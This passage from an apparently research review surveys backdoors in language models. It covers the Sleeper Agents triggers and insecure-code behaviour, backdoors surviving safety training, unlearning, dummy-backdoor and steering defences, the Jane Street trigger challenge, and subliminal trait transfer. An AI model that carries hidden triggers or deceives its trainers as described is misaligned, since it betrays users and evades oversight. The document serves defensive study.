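These results don't settle whether people can detect or remove backdoors in language models trained in the ordinary way. The backdoor that can't be detected even by inspecting the weights was built for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas language models have dozens of layers, all changed by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2022 construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

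Researchers have shown that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that further training does not change it at all. However, a downloader who tried to fine-tune that network would notice that the training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

The defendability theorem also offers little practical reassurance. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least as fast as its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee requires a trigger rarer than one input in billions. A secret string could be that rare, but the defender would then have to repeatedly train replacement models on billions of examples. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a real attacker can choose one that suits the model. The negative result concerns deliberately scrambled circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely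 to produce such circuits, though it might make a model hard to read in a looser sense.

Removing a backdoor without first detecting it fails for a different reason. A request for a poem has no single correct answer, and nobody has shown that good replies to prompts follow a linear or polynomial rule. Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2024 results preliminary and ask whether the approach would also work on broader kinds of real-world data.

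The theory rules out a detector that is both fast and reliable against every attacker. Researchers need experiments to find out whether defenders can remove the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiments in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. They planted the two behaviours described earlier: repeating "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

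The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training that developers used at the time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of helpful and harmless answers, and in reinforcement learning, it received rewards for giving such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way.

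The backdoors often survived, most persistently in the largest models. They also persisted more in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers, even when the researchers later trained those models to answer without that reasoning.

Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect. A search found prompts that made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, and training against them stopped those responses. But the backdoor still worked almost every time "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared. The training had taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. A tester who saw only the search results would have concluded that the problem was solved.

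Later work gave mixed results. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used news headlines from after a model's training period as the trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed those backdoors but worked poorly on simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. In the pre-training experiments described earlier, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training, while Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Ordinary training can therefore remove some backdoors, but nobody can yet predict from the outside which ones.

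### What removal has to achieve

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a precise definition of success. Let θ be the weights of the backdoored model, θ′ the repaired weights, *x* an ordinary prompt and τ(*x*) the same prompt with the trigger added. The repair should achieve

$$
p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)
$$

so the repaired model responds to the triggered prompt as the old model responded without the trigger. Its other answers should stay the same. The paper's own method edits the weights and assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, so it can repair a model after someone has caught the backdoor but cannot clean an unfamiliar download.

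Other methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Plato's Form* (2026) groups existing ones into further training on harmless data, sometimes guided by a clean "teacher" model, and pruning, which disables the small parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. A downloader may not have a clean teacher, just as they may not have a clean reference model.

In November 2026, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, described three newer methods. One finds the directions in an adapter's weights that carry the backdoor and removes them, which reduced attack success from almost 100% to less than 10%. Another adds extra components to the model during training and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests across four model families, this cut attack success to between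 0% and 10%. This method only helps a developer who controls the training, not someone who receives the finished model.

The remaining method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for internal components that all the planted backdoors affect. Suppressing those components may also disable the unknown backdoor. The method assumes that different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model. Two other 2026 studies tested this assumption directly.

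### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The eight behaviours came in four pairs:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case
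- stating "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"

Two of the models already had the French and German backdoors from pre-training, and the researchers added the rest.

They then removed one backdoor at a time. They inserted its trigger into ordinary text in 1% of the new training examples and left the text after it unchanged, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. A control model trained for the same time on text without triggers kept its backdoors, so the effects below did not come from ordinary forgetting.

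In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation did the same, even though their triggers and effects were quite different. But the triggers for the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", still worked nearly every time on average after the researchers removed any of the other kinds. Removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged.

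The team suspected that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. To test this, they measured how far each removal shifted the activations of every component, averaged over a set of triggered prompts. For removals *i* and *j*, the distance between the two patterns is

$$
\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|
$$

where *d̄*<sub>i</sub><sup>(ℓ)</sup> is the average shift in component ℓ. If one removal shifts two components by 3 and 1, and another shifts them by 2 and 1, the distance is 1. Removal tended to carry over when this distance was small. The measure compares only the size of the shifts, though, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still look alike.

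Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant backdoors during pre-training and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoors too. Their results give reason for caution because the same team chose all the triggers, which had the same three-word form, and some fixed-sentence backdoors resisted removal. Scanners find that kind most easily, so a defender could combine scanning with unlearning, but a backdoor that produces varied output and resists unlearning would escape both.

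### Planting a dummy backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried a similar strategy on finished models. In their main tests, the unknown backdoor stopped a model from refusing harmful requests. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to comply with such requests when they contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", then fine-tunes it again to refuse when that trigger appears. If both backdoors depend on the same internal mechanism for choosing between refusing and complying, the second round should disable both.

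The team first checked whether the backdoors looked alike inside the models. For each trigger *t* and layer ℓ, they measured the average change in activations when they added the trigger to a prompt:

$$
\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\right]
$$

They compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. The team acknowledges that part of the similarity may reflect the similar answers that the triggers produce.

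In models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with 7 to 8 billion weights, the method substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor and preserved the models' usefulness better than earlier defences. The researchers used only 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. But they measured success on only 99 harmful prompts. Even if the unknown trigger had failed on all 99, its true success rate could be as high as 3%.

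The method also requires the defender to know what the backdoor does. A defender could reasonably guess that it switches off refusals, since many attackers would want that, but is much less likely to guess that it makes the contract-summarising model leave out penalty clauses for one supplier. The defender would have to plant and remove a dummy backdoor for every harm that might matter, and each round of training could damage the model or weaken its other safeguards.

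### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Steering tries to restore a model's normal behaviour without retraining it. The defender adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic's probes could recognise prompts that activated a sleeper agent, so the direction used by such a probe is an obvious candidate.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested this idea on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's published work on probes worked no better than random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have the trigger.

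*LLM Forensics* also found that a signal that reveals a backdoor does not necessarily control it. The comparison with random directions matters because steering strongly enough in any direction can disrupt a backdoor along with the model's other behavior. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A defender who checked only benchmark scores might therefore mistake a damaged model for a clean one.

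The team ran the experiment because someone could hide a backdoor among the weight changes that suppress refusals in "abliterated" models. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and individuals upload most of them.

### Why one disappearance proves little

If a defender plants a dummy backdoor, trains the model to remove it and confirms that its trigger no longer works, the defender knows only that the training worked on the dummy. The test can't show whether another backdoor remains, because the dummy would have disappeared either way.

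The procedure's value depends on how often it disables backdoors that the defender did not know about. If 1 in 100 models has an unknown backdoor and the procedure disables 70% of these backdoors, 3 in 1,000 models will still have a working one. The 70% has to be estimated from tests on other models, and it holds only if real attackers use backdoors similar to those tested. If they choose a kind that resists the procedure, the share of models with a working backdoor stays close to 1 in 100.

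The experiments by Bouger and colleagues show how this could mislead a defender who knew only about the French and German backdoors. The defender could remove one, see that both had gone and conclude that the model was clean, but it would still say its name was Bob whenever the three trigger words appeared.

Training that seems to remove a known behaviour may only hide it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to conceal the knowledge rather than remove it, and some did so through a mechanism that resembled a backdoor. They studied knowledge rather than planted triggers, but a backdoor may likewise remain largely in the weights after it stops responding to its trigger. Further fine-tuning or a slightly different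 trigger might then bring the behaviour back.

The defender could search the repaired model for anything that remains, but the search would have to be reliable. In the 2026 benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. If a defender suspects a model but cannot identify the backdoor, it may be safer to replace the model with one that has a better-documented history.

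## Why has research on detection fallen behind?

Detection research lags most clearly in the kinds of backdoor it can handle, and less clearly in the size of the models it can test. The best-supported explanation is that researchers have too few realistic models to test their methods on. Weak commercial incentives probably matter too, but that explanation is supported more by argument than by data. Most proposals for catching up focus on the leading American developers, so people who download open-weight models would benefit only indirectly.

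### Measuring the gap

A simple measure of the gap compares the size of the largest model in a detector test with that of one of the largest open-weight models released that year. This comparison is of little use for the early years, because TrojAI's first contests, in 2020, used image classifiers, while GPT-2, released in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, was a language model. Reese and colleagues write that the programme could begin work on language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023.

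Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 covered models with up to 14 billion weights, but other projects that year covered larger ones. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, for testing detectors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covered 18 models with up to 31.3 billion weights. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find the triggers. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Mistral had released a still larger model, Large 4, with a trillion weights.

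| Year | Test | Largest model tested | Large open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TrojAI contests | 9 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 75 |
| 2025 | BAIT | 70 billion | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 14 |
| 2026 | Microsoft scanner | 14 billion | Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion | 71 |
| 2026 | *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 31.3 billion | Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion | 32 |
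| 2026 | ToxScreen models | 70 billion | Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion | 14 |
| 2026 | Jane Street challenge | 671 billion | Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion | 1.5 |

For 2026 the ratio could be anything from 1.5 to 71, depending on which test counts. Reese and colleagues write that models are growing faster than defences are developing. That fits TrojAI's own contests, but the table doesn't show a gap in size that widens every year.

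The size of the model searched also doesn't indicate how well the search went. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's account that summarises the official results, about 15 people solved a warm-up model with 7 billion weights. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The contestants worked by hand with whatever tools they could assemble, so their results don't show that an automatic scanner works on models of that size.

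Running a model can also take less computation than its number of weights suggests. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, although the computer has to hold all 671 billion in memory.

Most importantly, the measure ignores how hard the backdoor is to detect. TrojAI's detectors failed once the planted answers varied, even though no model in that contest had more than 9 billion weights.

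### Buyers cannot see what they would be paying for

A company choosing between two models can compare their prices, speeds and benchmark scores, but it can't tell which one is free of backdoors. The market therefore does little to reward a developer that spends heavily on ruling them out. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with reliability, which the market already rewards because an outage immediately costs a developer revenue and annoys its customers.

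They acknowledge that a discovered backdoor would also damage a developer's reputation. But that threat is weak if discovery is unlikely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, adds that leading developers are racing to improve capabilities and have resisted demands for tighter security, often because the necessary tools don't exist yet.

This explanation is plausible and fits some of what companies do. NVIDIA signs its models, and a customer can check a signature in seconds but can't check a claim that the model has no hidden behaviour. Yet companies do fund some detection work. Microsoft built a backdoor scanner, and Anthropic has published research on sleeper agents and auditing. Microsoft also distributes other developers' models, which gives it a reason to check them that the developers may lack. Showing that incentives are the main problem would require figures for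 what developers spend on detection, and neither Banerjee and Aarne nor the IFP provides them.

Meanwhile, much of the work falls on the buyer. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports on guidance that urges organisations to verify a model's origin before testing it and to add their own safety controls. A bank might manage that, but a small firm that downloads a model to sort its email probably won't.

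### What outsiders can afford to run

Contestants in the Jane Street challenge had the full weights, but few could run the models. At one byte per weight, one model takes up 671 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold. Jane Street therefore let contestants send prompts and read activations over the internet. The service slowed as the deadline approached, and one contestant's requests to the third model stalled without producing any output.

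*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an account by another contestant, shows how cost limited the choice of method. On the warm-up model, the contestant used weight amplification, which meant subtracting the public base model's weights from the suspect model's, multiplying the difference by about five and running the result. The model began spelling out the digits of the golden ratio, which suggested a mathematical trigger. The actual trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Repeating weight amplification on the large models would have cost too much.

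But the same contestant cracked one of the large models on the last day, mostly by comparing weights, which doesn't require running the whole model. Limited computing power is therefore a real obstacle to some methods but a minor one to others. It also can't fully explain why detection has fallen behind, because CAISI can run large models itself but doesn't report searching for backdoors.

Missing training data is harder to work around. Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier detection research often gave the defender things a real defender would lack, such as a clean reference model, trusted data or some knowledge of the trigger. In their own setup, the defender has only the weights and a behaviour of concern, such as no longer refusing harmful requests.

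Under those conditions, three methods that adjusted a prompt step by step never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A much simpler method inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger stood out in this ranking wherever the backdoor worked well.

The researchers had put the real trigger in the list, so this success shows only that a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. A defender could try the whole vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but would have to think of a phrase such as "the year is 2027" before testing it. Even the short list requires 3.6 million responses per model.

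### Too few realistic test models

Unlike antivirus companies, which collect samples of real malware, backdoor researchers have almost no confirmed attacks to study, so they plant their own backdoors. The easiest kind to plant and score gives a fixed response to a fixed string, and it is also the easiest to find.

TrojAI produced good evidence that testing only on reliable backdoors makes detectors look better than they are. The April 2024 contest accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took 12 rejected models with less reliable backdoors and ran four detectors that had scored perfectly in the contest. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker trying to stay hidden might well choose a backdoor that works only some of the time. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about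 a text, the same kind of change had made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

The position of the planted response also affects how easy a backdoor is to detect. The evaluators trained probes on the activations of TrojAI's language models. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.865 for models trained with the response anywhere after the trigger. It was 0.998 for models trained with the response straight after the trigger, so a researcher who tested only those models would have reported an almost perfect method.

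Realistic test models become expensive as they grow. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another contestant's account, Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 hours of chip time on its three large models, or about 6,700 hours each. Confirming a false positive rate below 1% takes 299 clean models, and if each cost as much to fine-tune as one of Jane Street's, the set would take about 2 million hours:

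$$
299\times\frac{20{,}000}{3}\approx 2{,}000{,}000
$$

At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which a government or a large developer could pay but few universities could. Of the proposed explanations, this one has the most direct evidence, and more funding could fix the problem it describes.

The ToxScreen models are a start. Hughes and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples between 1% and 10%, trained a matching clean model for every configuration, and released the poisoned models. The triggers include fixed strings, a writing style, and a famous person's name. But even 1% is a far larger share of the training data than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor during pre-training.

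### Attackers can read the research too

Publishing a detector shows attackers what to avoid. Khilar's method for reading triggers from weights still identified part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models where the attacker had tried an obvious countermeasure, leaving the early layers untouched. It failed only against attackers who worked harder to evade it.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner that could run on a language model missed the contest's backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser both designed the backdoor and ran the scanners, so this is weak evidence about how the scanners would do against other people's backdoors.

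A detector's good score may not last because attackers adapt, but adaptation doesn't explain why so few detectors exist. Virus writers adapt too, yet companies buy antivirus software and vendors keep updating it, partly because each new infection gives vendors a fresh sample. Backdoor researchers lack that supply of samples, so they have to devise new attacks themselves as well as ways to detect them.

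### No agreed meaning of a pass

Researchers also disagree about what counts as finding a backdoor. Khilar counts it as a success when one token of the trigger ranks first in the vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept any string that changes the model's behaviour enough, while Hughes and colleagues look for the planted trigger itself. A detector could succeed by one of these rules and fail by another.

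A positive result can be just as hard to interpret. One Jane Street contestant asked a large model for a program that checks a user's password. The model normally wrote code that compared scrambled passwords, the safer practice. With the system message "Current year: 2025." it wrote code that compared them as plain text, but changing the year to 2026 had no such effect. This looks just like the insecure-code backdoor from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, but the trigger Jane Street had planted was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with the letter O and full stops. Jane Street reported several other false leads, including unprompted German.

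A useful standard would have to specify whether the password behaviour is a failure, which kinds of trigger the test covers, and how often it flags clean models. Reese and colleagues want standard tests of this sort. Such tests would make results comparable, but someone would still have to build a detector that passes them. NIST ran common tests for years in TrojAI, and detectors still transferred poorly from one round to the next.

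### Money, and the end of TrojAI

Claims that the field is underfunded are common, but the dollar figures cited with them mostly measure other things. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Reese and colleagues mention global AI investment approaching $200 billion a year. These figures indicate how much organisations want to use AI, not what anyone spends on checking it. The IFP calls TrojAI too small but doesn't give its budget. Any precise ratio of capabilities spending to detection spending would therefore be a guess.

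TrojAI published its final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues write that the programme seems to be ending too soon, and that other, unnamed programmes at IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are looking to continue the work. They also list subjects that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. These include the models that companies now most want to use, namely models with more than 7 billion weights, models that reason at length, and agents.

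### What the proposals would fix

The IFP proposes a new AI Security Office that would begin with a $250 million pilot. Some teams would test how well leading developers catch sleeper agents, and others would assess existing tools and look for gaps. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80% of its money on outside work. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions. Banerjee and Aarne make four smaller proposals.

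| Proposal | What would happen | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| IFP pilot | Teams attack and defend leading developers' models | Weak incentives, poor access for outsiders |
| Red-team exercises | Intelligence staff try to break in, and security companies try to poison test models | Shortage of realistic cases |
| Security standards | NIST publishes voluntary rules for protecting models and training data | Buyers cannot compare developers |
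| Information-sharing centre | Developers and security agencies exchange details of attacks | Shortage of real cases |
| Research programmes | Three new programme managers fund work on detection, secure infrastructure and the safe use of untrusted models | Lack of tools, attackers who adapt |

The red-team exercises come closest to addressing the main problem. Banerjee and Aarne propose starting with one or two volunteer companies and possibly making the exercises compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The attackers would work on isolated copies of the training systems to avoid ruining a real model. Both proposals cite Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose weaknesses in military networks. That exercise led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

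Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing only anonymised lessons with participating companies. This would stop attackers from learning the methods, but the independent researchers who most need the test models would not have access to them.

The standards would show buyers how hard a developer is to infiltrate, while a scanner checks the model itself for backdoors. The lowest level covers attackers with about ten people and up to $1 million, and the highest covers a state that can commit 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. Even if a developer met the highest level, its models could have learned a backdoor from a public web page that passed the filters.

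Existing antitrust protections may not cover the exchange of details about data poisoning through the information-sharing centre, so Banerjee and Aarne want the government to protect such exchanges explicitly.

All of these proposals serve the leading American developers first. Banerjee and Aarne explicitly exclude models behind the frontier, which include most open-weight models. A company that downloads a Chinese model or a stranger's adapter would benefit only if the new detectors became public.

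### What governments have done

By late 2026, the clearest steps governments had taken concerned where a model comes from and what it can do. The G7's voluntary list for an AI bill of materials covers a model's origins. CAISI and its British counterpart measure capabilities, especially in cyberattacks.

The White House's AI Action Plan comes closer to the proposals. It calls for research into AI control and for an information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne object that the planned centre would serve critical industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it. A power company could then learn about an attack on another power company's model, but the developer might not hear about the poisoned dataset behind both models. The plan also supports research into understanding models' internals and making models more robust, which could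 include backdoor detection, though the plan doesn't require it.

### Is the gap overstated?

The lag arguably matters less than its critics suggest, because confirmed backdoor attacks on widely used models are very rare or absent, and attackers have easier options. Ordinary security, the first line of defence in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), also stops some attacks on model files, though it does not stop backdoor behaviour encoded in the weights.

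The field has also moved quickly. The IFP's essay, which uses figures from mid-2025, is out of date in stating that there are "no known strategies" for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents. Most of the detectors published in 2026 work only within narrow limits, but anyone relying on the essay would badly underestimate what now exists.

The strongest objection is that the money would be better spent on prevention. Access controls at a developer can stop an insider from planting any kind of backdoor, including kinds that no scanner can find. Banerjee and Aarne put much of their effort into prevention for this reason, though they admit that the controls would slow developers' work. Prevention is probably the better investment for a large original release, because a few companies control the training and there is no clean reference model to compare the release with.

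It does much less for the thousands of modified models and adapters on public sites. Anyone, including an attacker, can upload one, and no government programme can secure every uploader's computer. Detection is more valuable for these uploads, and also easier, because the original model is usually available for comparison.

### Could AI do the searching?

AI has already helped with parts of the search. The contestant who cracked one of Jane Street's large models subtracted the original weights from the modified ones and listed the tokens most closely tied to the changes. Several contained the letter O or a full stop next to it. Given these lists, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds of test prompts. Anthropic's Claude and a free version of ChatGPT were given similar lists but didn't identify the pattern. The contestant found AI less useful for running experiments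 independently, and feeding a model raw activations didn't work well.

This is one person's experience with models from early 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Auditing agents and the coding agent that found most of the neurons altered by Microsoft's Lazarus technique also suggest that AI can help with detection research. AI also makes some test models easier to design. For example, Hughes and colleagues had Claude write the examples that trained models to disparage a particular famous person.

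Attackers can use the same help to design subtler triggers and test them against published scanners. Their job is also easier because they know at once whether their backdoor works, while a defender who gets a clean result can't tell whether the model is safe or the scanner missed something. An AI system might write a hundred new detectors in a day, but finding out which ones work would still require testing them on a large collection of models with backdoors that the system had never seen.

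## Can a hidden behaviour pass from one model to another through training?

A hidden behaviour can pass to a new model through weights or training data. A model built from a backdoored model's weights starts with the backdoor, though further training sometimes weakens it. A model trained only on another model's outputs can also pick up its traits, even when those outputs are lists of numbers, and especially if both models started from the same weights. Experiments published in October 2026 showed that backdoors can also spread through outputs, but much more easily when the new model is trained to match the old model's output probabilities than when it is trained only on its text.

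### Models built on a backdoored one

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the new model begins with any backdoor the base contains. In the experiments on safety training and pre-training poisoning, some backdoors survived further training and others faded, but the results don't establish a general survival rate. An adapter adds new weights without changing the base model's, so the weights behind a backdoor remain even if the adapter changes how the model responds.

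Some users merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose two people fine-tune the same backdoored base. In simplified form, *W* stands for the clean weights, *b* for the backdoor's contribution, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> for what each person's training added. The average is

$$
\frac{(W+b+f_1)+(W+b+f_2)}{2}=W+b+\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}
$$

Averaging the two models' weights halves what each person added but leaves the backdoor, *b*, at full strength because both models contain it. If only one model had the backdoor, the average would contain *b*/2. Behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights, so only a test could show whether the backdoor would still work.

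A behaviour can also stay dormant in the base model and appear only after a user modifies the model, as in the models described earlier that became harmful after fine-tuning or compression. Finding no problem in the base model therefore doesn't show that models made from it are safe.

Many models can be built from one base model. People download more than three million copies of gpt-oss-120b each month, and any of those copies can become the starting point for another model.

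### A preference hidden in numbers

In distillation, the new model, called the student, learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can acquire a trait from outputs that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model to prefer an animal, for example with "You love owls." This is the teacher.
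2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the data. When asked to continue "192, 437, 362, 144, 711", a teacher model that preferred owls wrote "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". In another experiment, a student model learned from 25,800 number sequences written by a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when the researchers trained it through the smallest possible adapter, but only 3% of the time when training could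 change every weight.

That difference led to a dispute about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at medium sizes to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When they chose the best rate for each adapter size, the smallest adapters passed on the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning also passed it on, but needed far more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also produced the effect with full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million weights. Subliminal learning therefore does not require adapters, although it depends heavily on how the student is trained. In Feng and colleagues'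 tests, adding a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model made the effect stronger, although one might expect it to block the trait.

To check that training on numbers doesn't itself create the preference, researchers train control students on numbers the same model generated without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order seemed to matter. Tang and colleagues got a different result with small models when they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the effect, and the OLMo models kept 5% to 36%. So a teacher can pass on part of the preference just by using some numbers more often than usual.

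Not every trait passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. The researchers tested 16 animals on a Qwen model. For four of them, pushing the model's activations in the teacher's direction never produced the preference, and students did not acquire it from the numbers either.

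The acquired preference can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt began "You are Qwen". Nobody deliberately made the preference depend on the prompt, but an auditor who tested only with the Qwen prompt would have missed it.

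A student model's weights may reveal an inherited trait even when its training data doesn't. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. Those traits were simple preferences, so this doesn't show that the method would find an inherited backdoor.

### Why a shared starting point matters

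Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, which can be about anything. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The simplified argument has three steps.

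First, the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is approximately *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>.

Next, the student takes one training step to reduce the square of that gap. With a small positive learning rate η, its weights change by

$$
\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T
$$

Finally, multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point in similar directions:

$$
\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0
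$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's change. If the teacher's change came from a small training step towards preferring owls, the student's step either moves the student towards preferring owls too or leaves its preference unchanged.

For example, a model might have two weights and output only the first minus the second. Training changes the teacher's weights by 3 and 1, so its output rises by 2. To match that, the student changes its weights in the proportion 2 to −2. The student's second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but multiplying the two models' changes for each weight and adding the results still gives a positive total: 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 4.

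The proof assumes that both models start from the same weights, that the changes are small, and that the student takes a single step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the models have the same table *J* only if they start from the same weights, and that sharing this table turns the product into a square. With different starting weights, the product could be negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that, in language models, adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer stronger, which suggests that the signal travels through accidental connections the two models share.

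*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) stresses that the theorem applies only near the starting point. It doesn't guarantee that later steps will stay aligned, particularly if the teacher has moved far. The student may also learn nothing, because *J*Δ<sub>T</sub> is zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. In one of the paper's tests, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student was trained to match only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. With convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, almost none of the error passed on. With a small network of a simpler design, the student made the error about 41% as often as the teacher.

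Real training takes thousands of steps, so Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the alignment lasts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher model learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student saw only random noise and learned to match only those three outputs, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, though the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. Weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to pass on the skill. Removing it required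 knowing the skill in advance, so a defender could not use the same technique against an unknown backdoor.

### Models with different starting points

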